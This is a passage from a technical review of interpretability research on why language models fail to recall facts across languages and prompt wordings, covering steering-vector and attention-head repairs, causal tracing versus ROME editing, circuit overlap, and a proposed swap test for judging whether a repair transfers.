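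Lu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the wrong answers. In 21.7% of them, the right English answer was the top candidate at layer 21, so they attributed these errors to the conversion into the other language. They attributed the remaining 78.3% to an earlier failure of recall. The split depends heavily on the layer. According to the counts in their appendix, the right English answer was the top candidate in 12% of errors at layer 20 and in 51% at layer 26. The higher figure may include cases where the model answered in English, and the matching was loose, since a token counted as right if it formed any part of the answer. Still, conversion could account for well over a fifth of the errors.

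The first repair targets conversion. When asked outright to translate the answers from English, the model got 56.1% right, far more than it managed when it had to recall them. Both tasks relied on MLP layers 22 to 27, but the patterns of neuron activity were only partly alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (identical patterns would score 1). Lu and colleagues therefore built a steering vector from the difference between the two tasks:

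translation vector = mean state on translation prompts − mean state on recall prompts

They computed both means at the last token in layer 21 and added the vector to the running state there when the model answered a factual prompt. In cases where the model had formed the right English answer, the rate at which it converted that answer correctly rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. Chinese accounts for nearly half of this rise, since its rate went from zero to 67%.

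The second repair targets recall itself. In English prompts, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top candidate at the last token in 43.30% of cases by layer 16. In other languages the figure was 32.65%, which suggested that the model often failed to register what the prompt was asking. Putting five solved examples before the question made this happen more often. Lu and colleagues tried to capture that effect in a vector that works without the examples:

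recall vector = mean state at the last token of prompts with five solved examples

new state = old state + 2 × recall vector

They added it at layer 3, after choosing the layer and the factor of 2 on a separate set of prompts. The model then formed the right English answer for 51.6% of prompts in other languages, up from 29.3%. Many of the facts that had seemed missing must therefore have been in the model.

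With both vectors, accuracy rose by an average of 19.04 points across languages. The appendix gives a breakdown, which implies a slightly larger average gain:

| Language of prompt | No repair (% right) | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
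| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

An ablation supports the idea that the recall vector restores a shared route. For each relation, Lu and colleagues switched off the five attention heads that mattered most for English prompts. This hurt the answers the model had been getting right in other languages, but had almost no effect on those it had been getting wrong. With the recall vector added, switching off the same heads did harm in those cases too. Apparently the model had failed to use these heads when it answered wrongly, and the vector made it use them.

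Other results suggest a less specific effect. The recall vector raised accuracy in English by 11 points, although English prompts should already use an English route, and it did not change accuracy in French. Before the repairs, the leading candidate in the late layers was often nonsense, such as "WHAT", and the translation vector changed some of these to sensible answers. Both vectors come from prompts that clearly call for a short answer, which the bare Chinese prompts seem to have done poorly. The vectors may therefore work partly by getting the model to give a short answer.

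Leaving the five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the recall vector. The vector is an average of what such examples do to the model's state, and an average loses detail, so this result doesn't count against the diagnosis. But it does make the vector less useful as a practical repair. Retraining the whole model also gave higher accuracy overall, though the vectors came close in the three Asian languages. The vectors clearly beat having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back.

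### What the vectors were tested on

One pair of vectors helped in several languages. How strongly this supports transfer depends on which prompts Lu and colleagues left out of the averages.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers built the vectors from some of the ten relations and tested them on the others. The vectors still beat translating into English and back, and did about as well as retraining. A repair built from questions about, say, currencies and religions can therefore help with questions about instruments, so it must act on something more general than individual facts or kinds of fact.

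Every language in the test also contributed to the averaged vectors, so a gain in Korean may come from the Korean prompts used to build them. A proper test would build the vectors from other languages, such as French and Spanish, and apply them to Korean. One result suggests that this might work: translation vectors built separately for each language, which are native repairs, did about as well as the common one. If each language had needed a very different correction, averaging should have made the common vector less effective.

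Lu and colleagues also used only one template for each relation in each language, so a Japanese prompt about a country's currency always had the same form. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a vector that works for one phrasing also works for a paraphrase.

### Bypassing the final layers

Wang and colleagues repaired the conversion step in a different way. They replaced the last layers of the network with a single linear calculation, which takes the running state at layer *n* and estimates what the final state should be:

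estimated final state = β*W*<sub>*s*</sub>*h*<sub>*n*</sub> + *b*

The matrix *W*<sub>*s*</sub> and the constant *b* are estimated from 25 questions per relation that the model answered correctly. β corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate how much the state changes. In LLaMA2-7B the shortcut starts at layer 30 of 32. The rationale is that the ordinary last layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and that a simple rule drawn from successful cases will do so less often.

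The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.47% to 76.08% in LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Accuracy rose in every language and for all 20 relations. Retraining on the same number of examples brought LLaMA2 to only 72.26% and made BLOOM worse.

This is evidence of transfer between facts, since one shortcut per language was used for all 20 relations. It provides little evidence of transfer between languages, because Wang and colleagues fitted a separate shortcut and chose a separate β for each language, then tested each shortcut in that same language. They also measured accuracy on the whole dataset, including the questions used for fitting. It would be informative to test whether the Spanish shortcut improves answers in Catalan or Korean.

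The gains in English also raise doubts about the claim that the last layers cause errors by converting answers out of a largely English space. If that were so, bypassing those layers should help least in English. Yet English accuracy rose by 3.7 points in LLaMA2, not far below the average of 4.6, and by 11.4 points in BLOOM, more than the average of 8.4. The last layers may cause errors for reasons unrelated to language. In BLOOM, questions about which continent a place is on improved by 37 points, far more than any other kind. There are only a few continents, so the shortcut may have helped by steering the model towards the right type of answer.

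### Retraining the heads that route facts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, locate the problem before the fact is retrieved, in the attention heads that carry information between steps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that combine two facts, such as one asking for the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian, apparently because it had identified Faris as Canadian.

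To find the components responsible, they compared a run that gave the right answer with one that did not. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that estimates every component's effect at once:

estimated effect = (activity in the good run − activity in the bad run) × slope

The slope is how quickly the recovery score changes as the component's activity changes. Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation backwards through the network and so traced which components influenced which.

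Many of the neurons they found were the same in every language, including some that responded to the United States or Washington. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also shared by English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But the heads did not always pick up the right information. In the Faris example, a head that drew on "America" neurons in English drew on "Canada" neurons in Italian. Strongly amplifying the "America" neurons and suppressing the "Canada" ones changed the Italian answer to "Washington". This is a weak test of the diagnosis, because the intervention itself supplies the country, which is half of the answer.

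Sun and colleagues retrained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. They then tested the model on other questions in eight languages. Accuracy rose from 9.99% to 20.28% in Japanese and also rose in all seven other languages, by about 2.3 points on average. Sun and colleagues take this as strong evidence that they had repaired a mechanism shared between languages.

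Their control experiment weakens that claim. They also used the same Japanese questions to retrain the 100 heads that their method ranked least important. The table compares the results with those of retraining the whole model.

| What was retrained | Gain in Japanese (points) | Average gain in the other seven languages | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 most important heads | 10.29 | 2.29 | 0.22 |
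| 100 least important heads | 7.06 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Whole model | 12.36 | −1.96 | negative |

The supposedly unimportant heads produced about two thirds of the gain, both in Japanese and in other languages. Most of the transfer therefore did not depend on finding the right heads. Choosing heads by diagnosis made the repair stronger, but the fraction of the benefit that reached other languages stayed the same. Retraining a small set of attention heads instead of the whole model seems to have protected the other languages.

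The diagnosis may still have helped. Adjusting the 40 important heads worked better than adjusting the 100 unimportant ones in all seven languages, even though there were fewer of them. But the average advantage was only about 0.7 points, and with 1,000 test questions per language, some of that could be chance. The evidence that the adjustment repaired a shared mechanism rests on this small difference. The rest of the gain could be a general improvement from practice on two-step questions.

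English gained 4.39 points from the Japanese training, more than any other language except Japanese, although the model was supposed to route information correctly in English already. Here too, practice at combining two facts would explain the gain better than a correction to misdirected heads.

Sun and colleagues repeated the training with each of the other six non-English languages. Training on Arabic raised accuracy by 3.65 points in Arabic but by 5.60 in Vietnamese, so a repair fitted in one language can work better in another language than a repair fitted in that language. In Japanese, however, training on other languages raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 10.29 from training on Japanese itself, so most of what the model gained from the Japanese questions was specific to Japanese.

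### Shared heads alongside language-specific ones

A more recent study, *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026), used stricter controls and found both kinds of head. It tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. It also used questions that combine two facts, but kept only those for which the model knew both facts separately in the language of the question. It excluded questions that the model could answer from an incomplete prompt, since those answers might have been guesses.

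Kim and colleagues looked for attention heads that help pass on the intermediate answer, such as the country in a question about the capital of someone's country. One set of heads mattered in all five languages. Ablating it reduced performance on the two-step questions 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. They also found a further set for each language, and these sets barely overlapped. On average, heads shared by two languages made up 1.7% of their combined sets in Llama and 5.7% in Qwen. The method somewhat exaggerates the separation, because the researchers removed the heads common to all five languages before looking for the others. But heads used by two, three or four languages could still have appeared in several sets, and few did.

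Kim and colleagues then amplified the common heads on questions that the model got right in English but wrong in another language. These count as recall errors because the model could answer in English. Amplification corrected up to 51.7% of them without retraining. This is better evidence for a shared fault than Sun and colleagues' results, since the model had got every test question wrong in the other language before the repair. But it doesn't test the repair on a new language, because the common set includes only heads that mattered in all five languages.

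When a researcher finds a faulty head using prompts in one language, repairing it has a good chance of helping in other languages if they share that head. If only Korean uses the head, the repair will probably help only in Korean, even if the diagnosis is correct.

### Facts that models learn separately in each language

All of this assumes that a model which answers correctly in two languages is using one stored fact, but it may have learned the fact separately in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests this directly with a model trained on English and then on Persian, which have different scripts and almost no words in common. The researchers removed every mention of certain subjects from the Persian text, so that the model could learn about them only in English. When asked about those subjects in Persian, with plausible wrong answers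 as alternatives, the model showed very little sign that the knowledge had carried over, even for facts that it represented strongly in English.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by following a model through its training. How often a fact appeared in the training text largely determined whether the model learned it, whatever the language. A few facts transferred from one language to another, mostly those involving names of people, places or organizations.

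These results are hard to reconcile with a single store of facts that every language can use. They are easier to reconcile with the success of the vectors and amplified heads, because the training data probably included many of the facts directly in the languages those studies tested. A model could also store a fact separately in two languages but retrieve it with the same heads, so a repair to those heads would transfer even though the fact was not shared. But a model that answers correctly in English may have nothing to retrieve in Persian, in which case repairing access would not help.

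Storage may also be partly shared across languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an ablation that removed parts of a model's weights linked to particular facts. Removing the part common to several languages made the model forget the facts in all of them, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* finds that the mechanisms known from English largely apply in other languages, with differences between languages and between models.

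In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models with about seven billion parameters for answering the same question consistently across languages. After this training, the models showed less specialization by language, which suggests that their languages shared more of the models' internal representations. A repair that fails to carry over to other languages in one model might therefore carry over in a version of the same model trained this way.

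## The view that failed transfer may be the tool's fault, and how to test it

A repair can fail on a new prompt even when the diagnosis behind it is correct. The steering vector may be too weak for the new prompt or point in slightly the wrong direction, or a formatting mistake may disturb the model. Conversely, a strong enough intervention may correct answers on many prompts even though it acts on a part of the network that had nothing to do with the error.

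On this third view, transfer results alone cannot show whether two prompts use separate routes or share one. Researchers must first test what their tool can do on the new prompt. This view is compatible with the other two because it is about how to interpret the evidence, not where models store facts.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their test with garbled subjects, to choose the layer that ROME edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide to where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the output of five neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They also used ROME to write in a false answer at each of nine layers and measured how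 much the false answer's probability rose.

Edits did not work best at layers with a large tracing effect, as they should if tracing finds the best place to change a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit successfully.

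ROME's strength partly explains this. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing the answer. One goal, making the right answer more probable, is close to a repair, although the model already gave that answer. In every combination, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest when they left the subject garbled and trained the model to answer correctly anyway, which nearly reproduces the conditions of tracing.

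Their explanation is that tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it answers, whereas an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. A successful intervention at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fault was there. The experiment provides less evidence about failed interventions, because ROME rarely failed.

Later studies found a closer match in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the two measures had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better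 edits. Hase and colleagues tested individual facts, and averages over many facts can identify a generally good range of layers without helping with an individual fact.

Tracing may also give different answers for one fact. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL under three wordings:

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" led to layer 12.
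- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" led to layer 20.

Three wordings of a prompt about Seattle's Space Needle led to layers 18, 14 and 14. The evidence here is six prompts about two facts in one old model. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts, but they say that the variation needs deeper study and that the results tended to fall in the same region of the network.

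When several neighbouring layers have almost the same effect, a small disturbance can move the peak from one to another, so different peak layers may not indicate separate routes. The Space Needle prompts also show that the layer number is a poor guide to the route. In the two wordings that ended in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten leading candidates by layer 3, probably because the two words often occur together. In the third wording, which put "downtown" near the start, this early association disappeared. Yet tracing gave the third wording the same peak layer as one of the other two, which had different peak layers from each other.

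### Correct diagnoses that can look wrong

Sign errors in mathematics are the clearest case of a well-located fault that resists correction. Language models sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, partway through an otherwise correct calculation. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied these errors in five models and two kinds of problem. They replayed each model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measured which layers pushed the model towards it. In every model, most of the decisions about the sign came in the last quarter of the network.

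They then tried to reverse the errors by subtracting a single direction from the running state. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in one set of new problems. In Phi-4, it flipped almost none, although the decision's location was at least as clear. About 15 layers of Phi-4 wrote the sign redundantly, and the median gap between the two signs' scores was 17.8, which makes the higher-scoring sign roughly 50 million times as probable as the other. A researcher who worked only on Phi-4 might have concluded that the late layers did not contribute to the error.

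These are not recall errors, and the comparison is between models rather than prompts. But a model could be much more strongly biased toward a wrong answer under one wording than another, and a repair of fixed size would then correct only the weaker error. Testing the repair at several strengths on the new prompt would reveal this.

The whole family of tools may also be too weak. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), simple classifiers that read a model's internal states detected hazards almost perfectly, but the model often missed them in its answers. The paper tested four kinds of intervention, and the best result corrected 19 of the missed hazards, broke 4 correct answers and left 76% of the errors in place. If such a tool failed on a reworded question, the failure would reveal very little about the model's route to its answer.

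Formatting can have the same effect. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded how a model's internal state changed when they replaced one name in a question with another. They added this change to the model's state on a different question about the original name, then compared the result with that of replacing the name there. In Gemma-2-2B, transferring changes recorded from questions about another attribute removed 22% of the error from predicting no effect. The transfer did no better in two further sets of names.

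The researchers had left out the start token, a special marker that Gemma normally receives before any text. When they restored it, the figure rose to between 58% and 68%. The token also made the real effects larger, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But Gemma-2-2B went from passing one of three tests on the first set of names to passing all three on every set, which suggests that the missing token largely explained the apparent failure of transfer.

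The form of the intervention also mattered. A steering vector applies one direction, but a name may span several tokens whose states change in different ways. Chen, Yu and colleagues tuned 90 versions of a single vector and compared the best with a method that copied the change at each token of the name separately. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best single vector removed 13% of the error, while the token-by-token method removed 47%. The token-by-token method was reliably better in five of six models. A vector can therefore fail to transfer because it omits detail needed for the new prompt.

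### Different components, same computation

The case for separate routes rests partly on finding different components for different prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different components imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model should produce "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran each condition three times in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

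Their search method removes connections between components one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The resulting circuits differed more in structure between frequency bands than within a band. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, compared with 71% in the smallest. This could suggest that each band has its own mechanism, especially in larger models.

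But in the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy. The researchers excluded the smallest model, which was already poor at copying. They also tested connections found in only one band by adding them to the common core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. The connections that looked specific to one band were therefore useful for all of them, and the ratio of the two gains, 0.96, is much like a transfer ratio near 1.

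Much of the difference between circuits came from the search. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on the same frequency band in the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's data. If several connections can serve the same function, the search may keep different ones in different runs.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for completing a sentence with the right name. They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each completed every test sentence correctly when the researchers switched off all other connections. This shows that a network can contain more than one circuit sufficient for a task, but not that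 GPT-2 normally relies on both.

Copying differs from factual recall because the answer is already in the prompt. Most of the connections specific to one band also involved attention rather than the MLP layers that matter most for looking up facts, and changing word frequency is a smaller change than rewording a question. Still, these results weaken any argument that relies only on low overlap. Chen and colleagues' erasures are therefore better evidence for separate routes than their lists of knowledge neurons. Franco and colleagues found that circuits group by sentence template, but showing that the groups are separate mechanisms would require testing one template's circuit on another's prompts.

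### The swap test

The same reasoning suggests a test for repairs. A researcher finds a repair on prompt A and another on prompt B, and tries each on both:

1. Choose facts that the model gets wrong on both A and B but right on some other prompt. Set half of them aside for testing.
2. With the remaining facts, diagnose the errors on A and fit a repair there. Do the same on B without using anything learned from A.
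3. Try both repairs on both prompts with the facts set aside.
4. If A's repair fails on B, keep its location but refit its direction and strength on B.

The table shows four possible outcomes with invented numbers. Each figure is the percentage of errors that the repair fixes.

| Interpretation | A's repair on A | A's repair on B | B's repair on A | B's repair on B | A's location, refitted on B |
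|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Interchangeable components | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Absent knowledge or weak tool | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right place, wrong direction or size | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 55 |

**Each repair works only on its own prompt.** One would expect this if the prompts used separate routes. B's repair works on B, so the model holds the answer and the tool can bring it out there. Neither missing knowledge nor a weak tool therefore explains why A's repair failed on B. But the first four figures would be the same if the location were right and only the direction or size of the repair were wrong. A swap without the refitting step cannot distinguish these two explanations.

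**If both repairs work on both prompts**, the components are interchangeable for repair, even if the heads or neurons differ between the two diagnoses. The search may have picked different members of a group that does one job, as in the copying experiment. A general push towards correct answers would also produce this result.

If nothing works on B, either the model cannot reach the fact from B at all or the tool is too weak. Choosing facts that the model can recall on some other prompt makes missing knowledge less likely but does not rule it out when B is in another language. The researcher can check the tool by using it on something known to work. Quirke (2026) did this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* by confirming that the experimental set-up could transfer vectors that earlier research had shown to be reusable. This check is limited because a tool may work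 with one kind of vector and fail with another.

**A's location works on B after refitting.** The diagnosed location was right, but the two prompts need different corrections there. This could happen in heads like one in GPT-2 Small that handles both orders of two names but responds to roughly opposite signals for each order. The researcher should try changing only the strength before refitting the direction, since a repair that just needs more strength has come closer to transferring.

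Refitting creates a problem, because a flexible enough method may succeed at any location. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* for truthfulness, which is a general behaviour rather than a single fact. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B for intervention. Steering these heads with that method's own vectors worked far better than steering random heads, which seemed to confirm that the method had found the right location.

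Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as retraining across all the attention layers, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads had apparently come from the steering vectors, which were built from the same measurements used to choose the heads.

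So success after refitting at A's location means little unless it clearly beats refitting at random locations with the same amount of data and flexibility. Random locations do not always work. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), steering selected heads made models that process images and text better at judging directions, while steering the same number of random heads did not. That study used a fixed form of steering, which leaves less room for a random head to learn the task. A more flexible tool makes success weaker evidence for the location but failure stronger evidence against it.

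The swap itself has to be tried, because comparing the directions of the two repairs' vectors can't replace it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with eight templates per task. Once the task was known, the similarity between two templates' vectors was almost no help in predicting whether one would work on the other's prompts.

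### How much a native repair adds

An invented example shows how much a failed transfer should change a researcher's mind. Suppose that, before the test, separate routes and a shared route seem equally likely. If the routes are separate, a repair from A fails on B 90% of the time. If the route is shared, it still fails 40% of the time, because the vector is too weak, the format is wrong or the tool has some other fault. After a failure, the probability of separate routes is:

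0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

The failure raises the probability from 50% to 69%, which is far from conclusive. Now suppose the researcher also fits a native repair on B, and it works. The model evidently holds the fact, and this kind of tool can bring it out on B. With those explanations for the failure ruled out, a repair from A might fail on a shared route only 15% of the time, mainly because the two prompts need different directions or strengths. The same calculation now gives 86%.

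If the native repair fails too, A's repair would probably have failed in either case, and the result is almost worthless:

| Result of native repair on B | A's repair fails if routes are separate | A's repair fails if route is shared | Probability of separate routes after A's repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tried | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Works | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Fails | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The example assumes that a native repair is equally likely to work whether the routes are separate or shared, so its success alone does not favour either view. The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who initially gave separate routes only a 20% chance would end at 60% after A's repair failed and the native repair worked.

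A researcher should not repeat the calculation for every paraphrase as if each failure were new evidence. A single faulty vector or missing start token could make a repair fail on ten paraphrases, so those ten failures may be little stronger evidence than one. Failures of repairs that the researcher built independently would count for more.

The repair should also work well on its own prompt before anyone tests it on others. Nadaf found that a vector's accuracy on its home template strongly predicted its accuracy on other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. For country capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 66.5% on the home template and 63.2% on the others. Most apparent transfer failures came from vectors that were weak on all templates. Nadaf built the vectors from prompts with solved examples and did not select recall errors, so these figures are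 not transfer ratios for repairs.

### Why successful transfer is also ambiguous

With the same invented figures, a repair transfers 60% of the time when the route is shared and 10% when the routes are separate, so a success would raise the probability of a shared route from 50% to 86%. But if the repair is a general push that helps on half of all prompts, whatever their routes, the transfer rate for separate routes rises from 10% to 50%. A success then raises the probability of a shared route only to 55%.

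*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes one such push, a vector that makes models rely less on the prompt and more on what they learned in training. When the prompt contained a false answer, adding the vector often restored the true one, across several datasets and model designs. A vector like this could correct many recall errors without acting on the particular step that had failed. Similarly, retraining the attention heads that Sun and colleagues ranked least important still produced gains in other languages.

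A new prompt may also be easy to influence. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* tested vectors meant to make models state which hints had affected their answers. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors built from every dataset worked on one set of difficult science questions, including vectors that had no effect on the dataset they came from. According to the 2026 study, the effect depended mainly on which dataset the researchers tested a vector on. If a new prompt responds to almost any intervention, a repair's success on it is weak evidence about what it shares with the original prompt.

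One of Quirke's experiments shows how a control can expose this kind of false success. Switching off a few attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B made it worse at adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring the normal activity of one head repaired 82% of the damage on the same prompt. Quirke then copied this head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the answer to the addition more probable, which suggested that the head carried the instruction to add. But copying activity from another subtraction prompt raised the probability of that prompt's answer even more, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt. The experiment repaired damage that Quirke had caused, not a natural error.

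The equivalent control for a recall error is a repair built for something else, such as a vector of the same size taken from unrelated prompts or fitted to a different kind of error. Chen, Yu and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether a transferred change moved each question towards its own kind of answer. They point out that a constant push towards each question's own answers would have passed their original tests. In two larger models, however, the change from the correct name reduced the relevant error by 34–36%, while a change from a different name reduced it by at most 5%, a difference that a constant push would not produce.

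Another check is to apply a repair to questions that the model already answers correctly. The 2026 paper *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tested vectors built to correct reasoning errors by applying them to related problems that the models already solved. On one set of ordinary sentences, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 35.4%, apparently because the vectors made the model prefer one label. A recall repair could have the same fault. If it favoured the names of large cities, for example, it would look successful on any set of errors whose right answers were large cities.

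*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) therefore requires that the new answer be right, that existing right answers survive, and that the evidence be strong enough to rule out chance. In its tests of models choosing between actions, an intervention broke 52 of 264 decisions in Phi-3.5-mini but none of 211 in Qwen3-8B. In the swap test, a researcher could compare the numbers of errors fixed and answers broken with those from an equally strong intervention at random locations.

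## Evidence from reworded questions and longer contexts

Few experiments correct a wrong answer at chosen components and then reword the question. The closest ones test models that can recall a fact but repeat a false version of it from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

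### Two attention heads that oppose copying

Ortu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small favoured the false answer over the true one, or the reverse. Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the total effect in favour of the true answer. Both attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its score, but they do little to raise the score of the true answer. The researchers multiplied both heads' attention to the false answer by five, the most effective of the four factors they tried. GPT-2 Small then preferred the true answer in 50% of prompts, up from 4%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised the share of prompts in which it preferred the true answer from 30% to 50%.

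Many of the original wrong answers were not recall errors. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the models got right without the false statement, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 Small met this condition for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. They built a new set of 6,098 prompts that did meet it and got a similar result. The word "Redefine" also complicates the result, because it arguably invites the model to accept the false statement.

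Dotsinski and colleagues then kept the same two heads and the same factor of five but changed the prompt. In some versions they replaced "Redefine" with another word. In another they turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows their counts for GPT-2 Small, along with the net share of false answers that the change corrected:

net share corrected = (true answers after − true answers before) / false answers before

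| Prompt | True before | False before | True after | Net share corrected | Relative to "Redefine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 304 | 5,794 | 2,722 | 42% | 1.00 |
| "Validate" | 380 | 5,676 | 2,888 | 44% | 1.06 |
| "Assess" | 388 | 5,688 | 2,843 | 43% | 1.03 |
| "Verify" | 259 | 5,818 | 2,487 | 38% | 0.92 |
| "Fact Check" | 206 | 5,861 | 1,883 | 29% | 0.69 |
| "Review" | 116 | 5,986 | 1,824 | 29% | 0.68 |
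| "Redefine", then a question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 2,751 | 27% | 0.65 |

The last column is only a rough transfer ratio, because the counts do not show which correct answers the change made wrong, and the question version covers a somewhat different set of facts.

Replacing one word at the start of the prompt could therefore reduce the intervention's effect by almost a third. "Review" and "Fact Check" also produced the fewest true answers before the intervention, so these words probably make the model more likely to copy. If so, the two heads still have the same function, and a factor of five is too small for these prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues did not try larger factors in GPT-2 Small.

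Phrasing the prompt as a question was enough to raise the share of true answers from 5% to 50%. Strengthening the heads then cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but added only 593 true ones. In the other 1,403 cases where the false answer disappeared, the model gave neither answer, which fits the evidence from *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that such heads suppress copying.

The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of Ortu and colleagues' prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of these products' names include the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only for cars, electronics, and internet and telecoms. Once the intervention suppressed the false answer, GPT-2 Small may simply have copied the maker from the product's name. Dotsinski and colleagues add that prompts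 on other subjects may be harder or pose a different kind of task.

The method also worked poorly in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the search and found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. Llama may use more heads for this task, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

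### How editors score on paraphrases

Knowledge edits provide much more evidence about rewording, but the results depend on how the edits are scored. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model, with about two paraphrases of each. An edit passes on a paraphrase if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would say something else.

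In 2022, ROME's edits made the new answer more probable than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. The edits were still weaker on paraphrases than on the original wording. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the original wording and 63 points on paraphrases.

Meng and colleagues tested other editors on the same model with the same kinds of prompts. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still preferred the correct answer.

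| Editor (GPT-2 XL) | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rewriting knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

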